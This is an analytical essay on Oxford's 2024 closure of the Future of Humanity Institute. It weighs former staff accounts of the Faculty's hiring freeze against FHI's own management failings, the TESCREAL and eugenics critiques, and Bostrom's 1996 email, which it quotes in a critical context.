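# Was Oxford right to close Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute?

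## What the institute was and how it came to close

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large risks to humanity and humanity's long-run prospects. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), which administered its money and contracts. From 2020 the Faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds, and it shrank. Former staff blame the closure on university bureaucracy, and some of them also blame FHI's own management. Critics of FHI's ideas were glad it closed.

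Oxford has said little in public, so most of the detail comes from FHI's side. Anders Sandberg, who was on the institute's staff for 18 years, wrote its own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and several of his former colleagues for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), and put questions to the university.

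### A three-year project in a philosophy faculty

FHI's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, who gave Oxford more than £70m in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom, already a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty, heard of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over, but Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom remembers no single turning point. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. After that, FHI relied on extensions and new grants.

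In 2005 a philosophy faculty was a reasonable home for FHI, since Bostrom worked there and the early research was recognisably ethics. He and Sandberg both had backgrounds in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities, and FHI's first major project was an EU-funded study of cognitive enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which worked on related questions. It also belonged to the school created with Martin's gift, now the Oxford Martin School, whose purpose was to work across faculties.

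FHI's central topic then became existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which the survivors could never rebuild. Bostrom began a book on such risks in 2009, and its chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, started a programme on the governance of AI in 2017, and set up a biosecurity team. By the later years most of the research team were not philosophers, according to a statement from Bostrom that the Oxford Times quoted in 2024, though the Faculty still administered all of them.

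Two movements, effective altruism (EA) and longtermism, grew up close to FHI, and both figure in the dispute over its closure. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, helped found EA, which at first focused on poverty in the developing world. Many of its members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists rank reducing existential risk among the highest priorities because extinction would remove all of that future.

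FHI also had an unusual aim, which its staff called field-building. They tried to turn neglected topics into established areas of research with people, funding and institutions. According to Sandberg, this meant persuading other researchers that a topic deserved study, showing that progress was possible, writing research agendas and helping new organisations to start. Once a field could sustain itself, FHI would hand it over and look for the next one. Sandberg concedes that this work did not aim at the usual academic rewards, and a university department runs largely on those rewards.

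### Growth in money and staff

In its first years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director. By FHI's own count, they produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. They took on some of this work to cover costs. Sandberg recalls that there was strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and that appointment panels included members of the Faculty from outside FHI.

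The early sums were small compared with what followed. Sandberg's breakdown for the years up to 2016 lists about £2.5m from the Martin School, £0.9m from the reinsurance company Amlin for research on risk models, and £760,000 from private donors. Larger grants began to arrive in 2015, including €2m from the European Research Council. Elon Musk, whom the *Guardian* named in its headline on the closure, was a modest donor by comparison. The student newspaper *Cherwell* reports that he gave £1m in 2015, while the *Oxford Times* says FHI received only part of a £1m grant.

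Open Philanthropy, an EA-inspired funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was the donor that changed FHI's size. In March 2017, when FHI was spending about £1m a year, Open Philanthropy granted it £1.6m, including £1m for reserves. Its published reasoning, *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), mixes praise with doubts. To Open Philanthropy, a substantial share of FHI's most influential work seemed to come from Bostrom himself, and junior researchers seemed to have little senior guidance. Open Philanthropy was a friendly donor and wrote this three years before the freeze, so its reservations were not influenced by hindsight.

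The next award was about three times the total in Sandberg's breakdown of the earlier years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4m over three years. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives a total of up to £13.3m, with £6m up front, and describes the donation as the largest in the Faculty's history.

The largest parts of this money were for a training programme for early-career researchers and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The uncommitted remainder depended on successful hiring, according to the funder's record, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute therefore had to hire people to use its largest grant as the donor intended. Sandberg says that a large part of the grant stayed unspent, first because the Faculty had too few administrators to process the hiring and later because of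 the freeze.

FHI still grew quickly while it could. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Its offices were crowded, and a floor plan from October 2019 shows them at what Sandberg calls "maximal density".

### From the freeze to the closure

The main dates come from Sandberg's report, Ough's interviews, and the notice that replaced the Future of Humanity Institute's website when the institute closed.

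| Date | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The Faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising | FHI's closing notice; Sandberg; Ough, who puts the hiring freeze late in the year |
| 2021 | FHI moves from Littlegate House, its home since the early years, to Trajan House | Sandberg |
| June 2022 | Headcount is back at its 2017 level | Ough |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes a racist email he sent in 1996, with an apology; the university then suspends him and investigates | Ough |
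| August 2023 | The investigation ends in Bostrom's favour and he returns to work | Ough |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff contracts | FHI's closing notice; Sandberg |
| March 2024 | A researcher learns from an IT worker that FHI is closing | Ough |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes | FHI's closing notice; the local press |

Oxford has publicly confirmed the closure, but its statements to the press give none of the earlier dates, so FHI is the only source for the start of the freeze and the decision on contracts. Press coverage does not independently confirm either one. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes both dates from the notice, and the Oxford Times and Cherwell credit FHI's report or website. The June 2022 headcount and the March 2024 scene come from Ough's reporting among former staff.

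Still, there is no particular reason to doubt the outline. Several former staff described the freeze to Ough, and when he sent the university detailed questions, it replied with its general statement on the closure and disputed none of the dates. It is less clear who made each decision. In its notice, FHI blames the Faculty for both the freeze and the contracts. Ough writes that the university imposed the hiring freeze, and a spokesperson told Cherwell that "Oxford University" had decided to close the institute. A faculty and the central university can disagree, and the public evidence does not show how far they did here.

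Ough reports that the freeze was occasionally relaxed through negotiation. In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1m for FHI's early-career programmes, payable through the university, although fundraising was supposed to have stopped. In December 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a further £1.5m went to an outside charity for the Oxford offices that FHI shared with other longtermist groups. FHI therefore did not close for lack of willing donors.

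Sandberg attributes the departure of lead researchers, and of most of the promising junior ones, to the freeze. Numbers also fell in 2021, when the AI governance programme, by then FHI's largest team, left the university to continue its work as an independent organisation. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions, which would make the move another effect of the same dispute. By the summer of 2022 FHI had also lost Tanya Singh, who had run much of its operations, and the Faculty covered only a fraction of her hours with a part-time administrator.

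### Did the closure come without warning?

The news of FHI's closure in April 2024 startled its admirers, but people closer to the institute had long expected something like it. One staff session in 2019, before any freeze, was spent brainstorming threats to FHI's survival. Someone who was there told Ough, for his book, that many staff listed some version of "administrative headwinds", including a possible hiring freeze. After the closure became public, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of a blog FHI had helped to start, wrote under *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024* that they had known of the trouble for perhaps a year or two. Bostrom told Ough that he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out".

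The decision on contracts is the stronger evidence because it came months before the institute closed. According to FHI's closing notice, the Faculty "decided" in late 2023 not to renew the contracts, but Sandberg's FHI report says it "announced" this. If the Faculty announced the decision then, staff had several months' notice that their jobs would end; otherwise, they may have learned later.

Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, gave Ough an account that fits the less generous reading. He was at his desk in Trajan House in March 2024 when a university IT worker told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. He said that hearing it this way did not surprise him after a long "weird limbo". This is one man's memory, and others may have heard earlier and through better channels. The closure was common knowledge inside the institute by 12 April,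 four days before it happened, since Sandberg's final report came out that day. It would be wrong to say that FHI closed "without warning", though the phrase may fairly describe how some of its staff found out.

### What "right to close" can mean

Whether Oxford was right involves three separate questions, which can have different answers. Did the university have good reasons, such as an institute that had become too hard to administer or too far from the work of a philosophy faculty? Did it treat the staff, the director and the donors fairly, in the notice and explanation it gave them and the chance they had to find another home? Was the result good, given what FHI might still have produced and where its people went instead? Oxford could have had sound reasons but handled the closure badly, or it could have behaved correctly throughout and still lost something that it, or the world, would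 have done better to keep.

The answers also depend on whether the decision in question is the freeze of 2020 or the closure of 2024. When the freeze began, FHI was near its peak, with about 40 staff and a record grant still to spend. By the time it closed, it was much smaller and had lost its largest team, its most experienced administrator and most of its younger researchers. Closing FHI in that state is easier to defend than stopping its growth in 2020. But the freeze had contributed a good deal to the decline, so anyone who defends the closure by pointing to how little was left has to defend the freeze as well.

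## The dispute between the institute and the Faculty of Philosophy

All the former FHI staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the university meant the freeze, and other restrictions from the same period, to stifle their work. Oxford has never explained the freeze, so the Faculty's behaviour is the best evidence of the university's motives.

### The case against the Faculty

In his final report, Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI wanted to move fast and change direction, but the Faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and charities, and host conferences without taking each plan through the university's administration. He told Ough that the Faculty's idea of hiring was to appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and find a replacement 40 years later. Cherwell reports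 that he also complained of a "pressure to conform".

In the best-known example, it took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty. The funder and the university had both approved the grant, but FHI could not spend it until it reached that account. Staff joked that this much work should be a unit called "the Oxford". Carrick Flynn, who handled the grant at FHI, confirmed the number in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Sandberg's report. The emails are good evidence that the system worked badly. But this was one grant, and nobody has published a comparable count for an ordinary Oxford research group, so it is weak evidence on whether the Faculty singled FHI out.

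The Covid forecasting project is a more serious example because the delay may have affected people outside the university. During the first wave of the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that gave forecasts to officials in several governments and, by Sandberg's account, reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that he found this frustrating, but he attributed it to academia processing grants too slowly for a crisis. His explanation applies to universities in general and doesn't assume any ill will from the Faculty.

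Hiring was a more persistent problem. According to Sandberg, FHI found it "nearly impossible" to appoint senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy, a severe limit for an institute that worked on AI and pandemics. He adds that the demand that candidates have a conventional academic career sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. A former team member told Ough that FHI had lost a recruit because the Faculty moved slowly. FHI also had to follow Oxford's pay scales, however much its donors were willing to give.

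The administrators made up for these difficulties by working very long hours. Tanya Singh sometimes worked 22 hours in a day, a figure Flynn said was literal. He wrote that such work had done terrible damage to some colleagues' health, family lives and careers, and that he did not want anyone to imitate it. He concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it."

Bostrom thinks the Faculty obstructed FHI deliberately. He said new rules and procedures in 2019 and 2020 were "instituted to throw sand into the gears", and that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI then. Several staff told Ough that relations worsened in 2018, when Chris Timpson became the Faculty's chair. Timpson declined to comment. But a small, overworked faculty office could have caused much the same problems as those staff describe.

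### Oxford's stated reasons

Oxford has made two short public statements about the closure. It told Cherwell that it had taken a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team for its contribution to the study of humanity's future. It told the Oxford Times that it had decided on closure after considering "the best structures" for its research, as it regularly does, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. Oxford did not criticise FHI's conduct or research in either statement.

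Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This is his account of a private exchange, though Ough says Oxford has not contradicted it. The phrase presumably means the staff and time to handle contracts, payroll, purchases and grants.

The explanation is believable for 2020. FHI had outgrown the Faculty that housed it, and even Sandberg mentions the Faculty's shortage of administrators. The explanation is harder to accept for 2024, when FHI had shrunk to a fraction of its former size. FHI also had money that might have paid for more administrators. An anonymous commenter on the forum inferred from Sandberg's description of the grants that FHI must have had about £10m in the bank in 2020. The figure does not come from financial accounts, but it fits what Sandberg says about unspent money. Oxford has not publicly explained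 why it could not use some of this money to expand the struggling office.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab that would sit within the Faculty of Philosophy and do "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes the university designed it as a replacement. A new lab may need much less administration than FHI did, so the announcement does not refute the bandwidth explanation. But the Faculty evidently had room for a new group on a related subject, so "bandwidth" may have been a polite way of saying that FHI was more trouble than the Faculty thought it was worth.

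### FHI's part in the breakdown

The best evidence that FHI was difficult to host comes from people who worked there. In a section of his report called "Where we failed", Sandberg says that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He writes that it made serious missteps several times because it misjudged how other parts of the university would receive a message. He also thinks that FHI kept its informal early structure for too long as it grew. Sandberg had good reason to defend the institute, which makes these admissions more credible.

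Many of the known offences were small. The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges. Ough heard this described as typical. None of these offences would justify closing a research institute, but a faculty administrator who dealt with them every month might well have become less willing to do FHI favours.

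FHI's employment policy probably also added to the Faculty's workload. Sandberg explains that FHI gave people two- or three-year contracts because Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and that it offered extensions to only about 30% of them. This let FHI take chances on unusual people, but it also meant that FHI had to recruit often, and the Faculty had to process the appointments.

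Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh puts more of the blame on Bostrom than any other insider who has spoken publicly. He ran much of FHI's administration and dealt with the Faculty for four years, then became the founding executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge. In the forum discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that "garden variety incompetence" in Bostrom's management of the relationship was probably the largest single cause of the outcome. He was responding to another commenter's suggestion that incompetence might explain Oxford's behaviour, and later said that his wording was blunter than usual but that he stood by the claim. He also objected to the praise for heroic overwork. He thought FHI's leaders admired people for working absurd hours when they should have fixed the problem, which they could have done early on.

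Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the relationship well, but he left before the freeze, so he is partly guessing about what caused it. He thinks Oxford behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than one should expect from a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to be there, and benefited from its name. Ó hÉigeartaigh compared the later years to a failing marriage in which each side interpreted everything the other did in the worst way. Flynn, who had 3.5 years of experience with the Faculty, replied that he would divide the blame differently but took this view seriously.

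Owen Cotton-Barratt reached a similar judgement while FHI was still open. He had built its Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore, and resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. Cotton-Barratt sent the letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some allies, and someone else passed it to the Faculty. Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

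The freeze was already in force when Cotton-Barratt wrote the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The letter is useful as evidence about FHI's management because Cotton-Barratt was a senior colleague who wanted FHI to survive, and he wrote it before the closure. According to all the accounts Ough collected, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty.

FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to make the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university. Staff told Ough that this "did not go down well". A donor who asks a university to change how it governs a department puts the university in an awkward position, even when the request is sensible, and the Faculty would have learned that FHI had complained to its superiors. But FHI could neither hire nor raise money, so it had few less confrontational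 options left.

### Whether the research was the problem

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the Faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of FHI.

FHI's fame may have mattered less to the Faculty of Philosophy than to FHI's admirers, who often assume that Oxford was foolish to give up such a famous group. In a forum discussion of Sandberg's report, one commenter pointed out that FHI's celebrated papers might look like a short list to an ordinary philosophy faculty, given that the institute had run for nearly two decades. Cotton-Barratt suggested in reply to the report that FHI had at first benefited from Oxford's prestige and later added more to it than it had taken. If he is right, the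 Faculty may have seen mostly what FHI took. Much of FHI's later reputation was among technologists, policymakers and effective altruists, whose admiration does little for a philosophy department's standing among other philosophy departments.

Another objection is that FHI's work had stopped being academic. One forum commenter sympathised with Oxford because the line between research and activism had blurred, citing an FHI proposal for a new UK institute for biological security. The commenter agreed with the proposal but did not think it belonged in a university. Someone else replied that social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time, many far more controversial, and that a biosecurity proposal during a pandemic was unlikely to have bothered Oxford.

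The reply is the stronger argument. Another part of Oxford had encouraged this kind of work. According to Sandberg, the Martin School under its director, Ian Goldin, expected researchers to show how their findings could change the world. Oxford has never publicly accused FHI of activism.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended Bostrom by arguing that refusing to conform had kept FHI's work good. He said other institutes in similar positions had given in to academic and political pressure and become hollow, and he named the Cambridge centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to build as an example. On this view, 19 years of original research justified bad relations with the Faculty.

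Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that Habryka was conflating the defence of FHI's intellectual independence with ordinary administration. To protect that independence, Bostrom had made some decisions with serious downsides, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought many of them were right. But he said much of the friction came from administrative matters that had little to do with ideas. This seems correct, since FHI could have cancelled a SIM card or filled in a risk assessment without making its research less bold. Habryka's argument works better for hiring, where the Faculty's preference for philosophers with conventional careers did bear on what FHI could study. After talking privately with other people from FHI, Habryka partly came round to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. He accepted that a lack of empathy and practicality towards the university had harmed both sides, and warned against a one-sided history.

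### The failed rescue plans

During the freeze, FHI's senior staff considered several ways out. Bostrom could have kept directing the research and handed the management to a chief executive, which would have dealt with Cotton-Barratt's main criticism. FHI could also have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing, or left the university altogether. A transfer to the Faculty of Physics may have been the most promising idea, since FHI would have kept the Oxford name and left the Faculty of Philosophy. That plan got as far as discussions with Physics.

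None of these plans succeeded. Staff told Ough that they were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, and that they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer. If it did, this would be the most damaging fact in the dispute, because a faculty that lacked the capacity to run FHI should have been glad to see someone else take it. But no known document or named witness supports the suspicion. Physics could also have hesitated to take on a group with few physicists and a history of administrative trouble.

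Oxford seems to have considered other options for FHI. A forum commenter recalled that, some time before the row over Bostrom's 1996 email, a review had consulted them about FHI's position in the university and its options. That is consistent with Oxford's statement about considering the best structures for research. The university has not published the review's findings, so it is impossible to tell whether it rejected a transfer on the merits or never seriously considered one.

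### How unusual was the freeze?

Richard Chappell, an academic philosopher, wrote in a comment under Sandberg's report that he was shocked by the ban on fundraising, which sounded "extremely unusual" to him. Universities generally want their research groups to bring in money. Chappell wondered whether Oxford had hurt itself financially for the sake of academic politics.

The anonymous commenter who estimated FHI's reserves at £10m was replying to Chappell. The commenter argued that FHI could survive a halt to fundraising with that much money, and that it was better to ask what had gone so wrong at FHI that the Faculty took this step and could not resolve matters in the following two or three years. That is a fair question, though the commenter assumes that the problems were FHI's. The reserves also could not make up for the ban on hiring, because FHI could not replace the people who left.

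The freeze on new grants and hiring is the hardest part of Oxford's conduct to justify, whatever one thinks of Bostrom's management. It lasted, with occasional exceptions, until FHI closed, and the Faculty has never said publicly what FHI would have had to do to end it. A temporary halt would have been easy to defend, because an overloaded office might reasonably refuse new grants and staff until it had dealt with the existing ones. No Faculty minutes on the freeze appear to be public, and this judgment could change if Oxford releases some.

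### The Global Priorities Institute as a comparison

Comparing FHI with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a similar group under the same Faculty, is one way to test the two accounts. GPI opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good, and it worked on many of FHI's subjects, including existential risk, the ethics of the long-term future and AI. It also had close ties to effective altruism, and the two institutes ended up in the same building. FHI staff say their relations with the Faculty worsened from the year GPI opened, but GPI was still running when FHI closed.

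The Faculty could therefore tolerate a longtermist institute for several years. GPI differed from FHI in ways that probably helped. Its first director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor, and the economist Eva Vivalt succeeded her. Its researchers published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and Ough calls it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". Some of its administration may also have been handled outside the university, since Open Philanthropy gave £2,065,000 for GPI's operational costs through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation. It later gave a total of £2,395,000 more through the charity and Oxford.

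The comparison with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) seemed to strongly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that FHI's troubles came largely from how its leaders dealt with the Faculty, until GPI also closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. GPI gives no reason for the closure in its published history, and Oxford does not seem to have offered one. If GPI ran out of money or its researchers chose to move on, the comparison still counts against FHI's management. If the Faculty pushed GPI out, even a well-connected institute with conventional publications could not last there, and Bostrom's neglect of university politics would matter less than his critics think.

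The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's old neighbour in Littlegate House, still exists as the Uehiro Oxford Institute, with money from a Japanese foundation. Its *New Interim Director for UOI* announces that Thomas Douglas will take over from Roger Crisp in October 2026. Oxford can evidently keep a donor-funded ethics institute going for more than 20 years. But the Uehiro Centre stayed closer to ordinary academic ethics than FHI did, and it never tried to become a 40-person institute with computer scientists and biosecurity researchers.

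## The critics who welcomed the closure, and whether Bostrom's email caused it

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes human genetic enhancement, gave the clearest welcome to FHI's closure. Its blog post *End of the Future of Humanity*, published the following week, ends by calling the closure "good news for the future of humanity". The group had criticised Bostrom since at least 2006, and it objected to his ideas. It described effective altruism, longtermism, transhumanism and genetic enhancement as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". It did not discuss the freeze or Oxford's treatment of the staff.

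Cherwell's headline used a harsher phrase, "eugenics on steroids", which the newspaper reported as a verdict on FHI's work. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children. The phrase comes from Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who identified as a longtermist until about 2019 and then became one of the movement's fiercest critics. Torres used it to describe longtermism as a whole in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in January 2023, 15 months before the closure.

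Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru made the academic version of the case in a paper called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, an issue of the online journal First Monday dated 14 April 2024, two days before FHI closed. The paper and the issue both criticise ideas that FHI helped to develop, but neither is a reaction to the closure, so it would be a mistake to cite either as approval of what Oxford did.

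### The argument from eugenics

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an optimistic strand of transhumanism that formed in the early 1990s, and cosmism is close to it. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how it reasons and makes decisions. Gebru and Torres group all seven together because they think they share origins, members and a vision of the future.

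Their argument starts with the history of eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025) outlines in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first wave began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see transhumanism as the link between the two because eugenicists developed it. Torres's main example is the biologist Julian Huxley, who hoped people would come to "believe in transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

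Ancestry alone would prove little, so Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survived. They point to the importance people in these movements attach to IQ, and to the support some of them have given Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Many scholars regard Murray's claims about race and intelligence as scientific racism. Some of the evidence in Truthdig comes from people close to FHI. Sandberg and Savulescu used data from *The Bell Curve* in a book chapter that linked IQ to poverty and crime. Torres also quotes Carla Zoe Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, who wrote that intelligence "plays a dominant role in EA".

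Finally, Gebru and Torres say that current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. This money, they say, encouraged the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do almost any intellectual task. They argue that nobody can test such a system properly because nobody has specified what it is for. They also say the companies building it harm marginalised people and evade accountability by using what *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, calls "the language of 'safety'".

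FHI fits this story well because it took money from Musk and from Moskovitz's grantmaking organization, and it brought the study of existential risk into Oxford. If the ideas are harmful, an institute that made them respectable was also harmful, and its closure is a gain. The Center for Genetics and Society comes close to saying this when it describes Oxford as trying to "slide away from two decades of association with this kind of thinking".

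### Bostrom on "dysgenic pressures"

The passage that Torres uses to connect eugenics with existential risk comes from a 2002 paper on existential risks, which Bostrom wrote before founding FHI. He included "dysgenic pressures" ("dysgenic" is the opposite of "eugenic") in his list of possible existential risks. He wrote that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated "in some places", and that if this continued for long enough, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

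Torres thinks the phrase "in some places" has a racial meaning, since white people had lower birth rates than other groups at the time. But Bostrom did not mention race in the passage. He also largely dismissed the risk, saying that IQ scores had risen over the previous century and that human evolution was too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. He was listing everything that might ruin humanity's future, and such a list will include some unlikely risks like this one.

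A later text, a 2017 book chapter, is more relevant to FHI because Bostrom and Sandberg were by then long-standing colleagues at the institute. In it they repeated that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of white and nonwhite people. Citing a paper for one finding does not mean endorsing the rest of it, but Torres is right that the two men kept returning to a topic with an ugly history and relied on some of its older literature.

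Bostrom did condemn the old eugenics. He called racism "unacceptable" in an essay on transhumanist values, and an FAQ he mostly wrote for the World Transhumanist Association rejects the coercion and racial assumptions of earlier eugenics programmes. Torres quotes these statements but does not believe the movement lives up to them. The disagreement is partly about whether enhancement that people choose freely is still eugenics in any sense that should worry us. Many philosophers who defend such enhancement accept the label "liberal eugenics" and think the original movement was evil because of its coercion and racism.

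### Do the seven ideas belong together?

The writer Ozy Brennan replied to Gebru and Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space. The label also covers people who disagree about what to do about AI. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he thinks AI will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed.

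Brennan grants that the label has a use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise most people, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Torres gives the similarities more weight, writing that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Both descriptions can be true, but when deciding whether to build an AI system next year, the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen matters more than the assumptions they share.

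The objection is weaker in FHI's case than in that of Silicon Valley in general. Bostrom, Sandberg and their colleague Eric Drexler had all been Extropians. People at FHI had also helped to start effective altruism and the blog that LessWrong grew out of, and Bostrom's work helped to inspire longtermism. Few other organisations had ties to so many parts of the bundle. Even so, researchers who joined FHI to forecast Covid cases or study AI regulation were not endorsing Bostrom's transhumanism by doing so. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres accept a similar point about AI, saying that these ideologies drive the race to AGI even though not everyone in the race subscribes to them.

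Brennan also answers the charge that longtermists would sacrifice living people for imaginary future ones, arguing that most of the harm from climate change will fall on people who do not exist yet, and few people think it cruel to take them into account. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, since whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to cause human extinction within 30 years. This is a good reply to the charge of callousness, but it does not answer Torres's evidence about race and IQ, because Brennan says little about the history of eugenics.

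### From bad ideas to a closed institute

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where these ideas came from and what they lead to, it does not follow that Oxford should have closed FHI. Universities employ many people whose views their colleagues consider dangerous. Torres is as severe about the philosopher Peter Singer, who has argued that parents and doctors may kill some severely disabled infants, but Princeton employed Singer for more than 20 years despite protests. Academics normally respond to a bad argument by publishing a better one, which is what Gebru and Torres set out to do. They end their abstract by urging researchers to work on defined tasks that they can make safe, but this is advice about how to build AI, and FHI did not build AGI.

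A stronger case for closure would need evidence about how FHI behaved as an institute, such as proof that it faked results, discriminated against staff or did incompetent research. Such proof would count whatever one thought of longtermism. Torres's article relies on published texts, old emails and personal associations. These can show that some people at FHI held objectionable views or were careless about whom they associated with, but they are little evidence of how the institute treated people.

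The timing also weakens the critics' case. Ough reports that FHI largely wound down its work on human enhancement, the research closest to eugenics, in the early 2010s, a decade before the closure. When Oxford closed it, the institute worked mainly on AI, pandemics and the long-run future. Gebru and Torres would say that talk of an AI apocalypse belongs to the same tradition as eugenics, but this is the most disputed part of their argument and a weak basis for ending people's jobs.

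The closure also gave the critics little of what they wanted. Two and a half years after FHI closed, *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety that builds on Gebru and Torres, still describes the whole AI safety community as having "deep ties to eugenics". If the problem is a movement with many organisations and rich donors, closing one small institute that was already barely functioning could do little about it.

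### The 1996 email and the apology

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics. In a discussion on the Extropians' mailing list about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that he liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style. He gave as an example the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought was true. He said he did not dislike black people and based the claim on what he had read about average IQ. He added that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out using a racial slur. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

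Torres came across the email in 2022 while researching eugenics and longtermism, and contacted people from the original discussion to check that it was real. Torres also asked Sandberg, who apparently warned Bostrom. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself with an apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter.

Bostrom wrote that he "completely" repudiated the email and found the slur repulsive. He said that unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He wrote that whether genes also played a part in differences between groups was outside his area of expertise, and that he would leave the question to others.

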